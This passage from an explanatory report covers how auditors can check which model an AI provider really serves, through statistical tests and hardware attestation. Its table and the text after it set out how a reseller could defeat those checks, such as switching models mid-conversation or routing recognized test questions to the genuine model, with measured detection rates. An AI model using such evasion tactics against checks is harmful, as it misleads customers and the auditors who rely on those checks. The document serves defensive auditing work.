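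The auditor has to collect LINEUP's references at almost the same time as the replies. In an earlier run, when the two were collected two to four days apart, the test rejected three of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. LINEUP is therefore a poor tool for investigating a conversation from last month. It also uses the official API as its reference, so it can't show whether the developer has changed the model.

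### How a provider could defeat the tests

Resellers have a strong financial reason to substitute models in long conversations, because each request includes everything said so far, so later turns cost the most. In Tian's data, switching to a cheaper model after the fourth of eight turns cut the bill by 52% to 61%. The switch also hid the substitute, which imitated the style of the earlier answers. The table shows how well this and other tactics worked in Tian's experiments.

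| Tactic | Measured effect | Possible defense |
|---|---|---|
| Switch models partway through a conversation | A text classifier's detection of Haiku posing as Sonnet fell from 87% to 54% | Compare replies with the real model's replies to the same conversation |
| Replace only a quarter of the later turns | LINEUP caught about 35% of cases after eight turns | Check more turns |
| Recognize test questions and send them to the real model | A simple classifier recognized 98% of several common types | Use ordinary messages as the test |
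| Write eight answers with the substitute and send the one most like the real model | LINEUP's detection fell from 90% to 78% | Keep the scoring method secret |

The last tactic is expensive because the reseller pays for eight answers to deliver one. Sending test questions to the real model costs very little and is harder to counter. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests each question separately and combines the results so that a few suspicious ones count heavily. This helps if the reseller recognizes most of the test questions, but not if it recognizes all of them.

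A cooperative provider could make checking much easier. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that compares the provider's tokens with those a trusted copy of the model would choose using the same seed. It tolerates small rounding differences and reliably detects wrong settings in batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Because it checks each batch as a whole, it can't confirm one short answer to customer A. A second version also compares the model's internal calculations and can detect errors from as little as one token, but the provider has to supply data about those calculations.

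### Hardware attestation

Statistical tests use a server's answers to infer what it is running. Hardware attestation has the server's chips sign a statement of what is running. Attestation relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter from outside.

According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware in effect hashes the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key traceable to the chip's manufacturer. A customer can check this signature before sending any data. NVIDIA's graphics chips, which do most of the calculations, extend the protection to the weights, prompts and answers while the model is running.

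*EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the processor's signed report contains measurements of the software that started up. For NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the graphics chip's signed report confirms that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA product running in protected mode. Neither report confirms that a particular model produced a particular answer.

The shop could close this gap if it ran its own model. It would write startup software that loads only a release whose hash matches the signed manifest H(M), so the measurement of that software would also show that the server can load only the approved weights, prompt and tool definitions. The same software could hash each complete input and output and sign the hashes with a key that never leaves the protected area. An investigator could use these signatures to link customer A's answer to one release and one input.

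This would cover the old help article and the saved memory, because both were in the input. It would not show that the article was correct, or that the order lookup, which ran on another server, had worked properly. A safety classifier or request router outside the protected area would need its own attestation.

Investigators would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could have made a mistake or lost control of its signing keys. They would also need someone they trust to review the measured software, because the hardware will sign harmful code as well as harmless code. If xAI had run Grok in such an environment in July 2025, the update that added the old instructions would have produced a valid report with a new measurement. That would have helped to date the change, but only if somebody had saved the reports.

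The slowdown is modest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the encrypted link between the two types of chip adds less than 7% overhead for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and close to zero for one with 70 billion. It lists Azure Confidential VMs and Google Cloud Confidential Computing among the products on sale. Customers of these products rent a protected machine and decide what to run on it, which would suit the shop once it had its own model. To get the same evidence about a model it rents through an API, the shop would need the developer to run that model in a protected environment and provide the signed reports.
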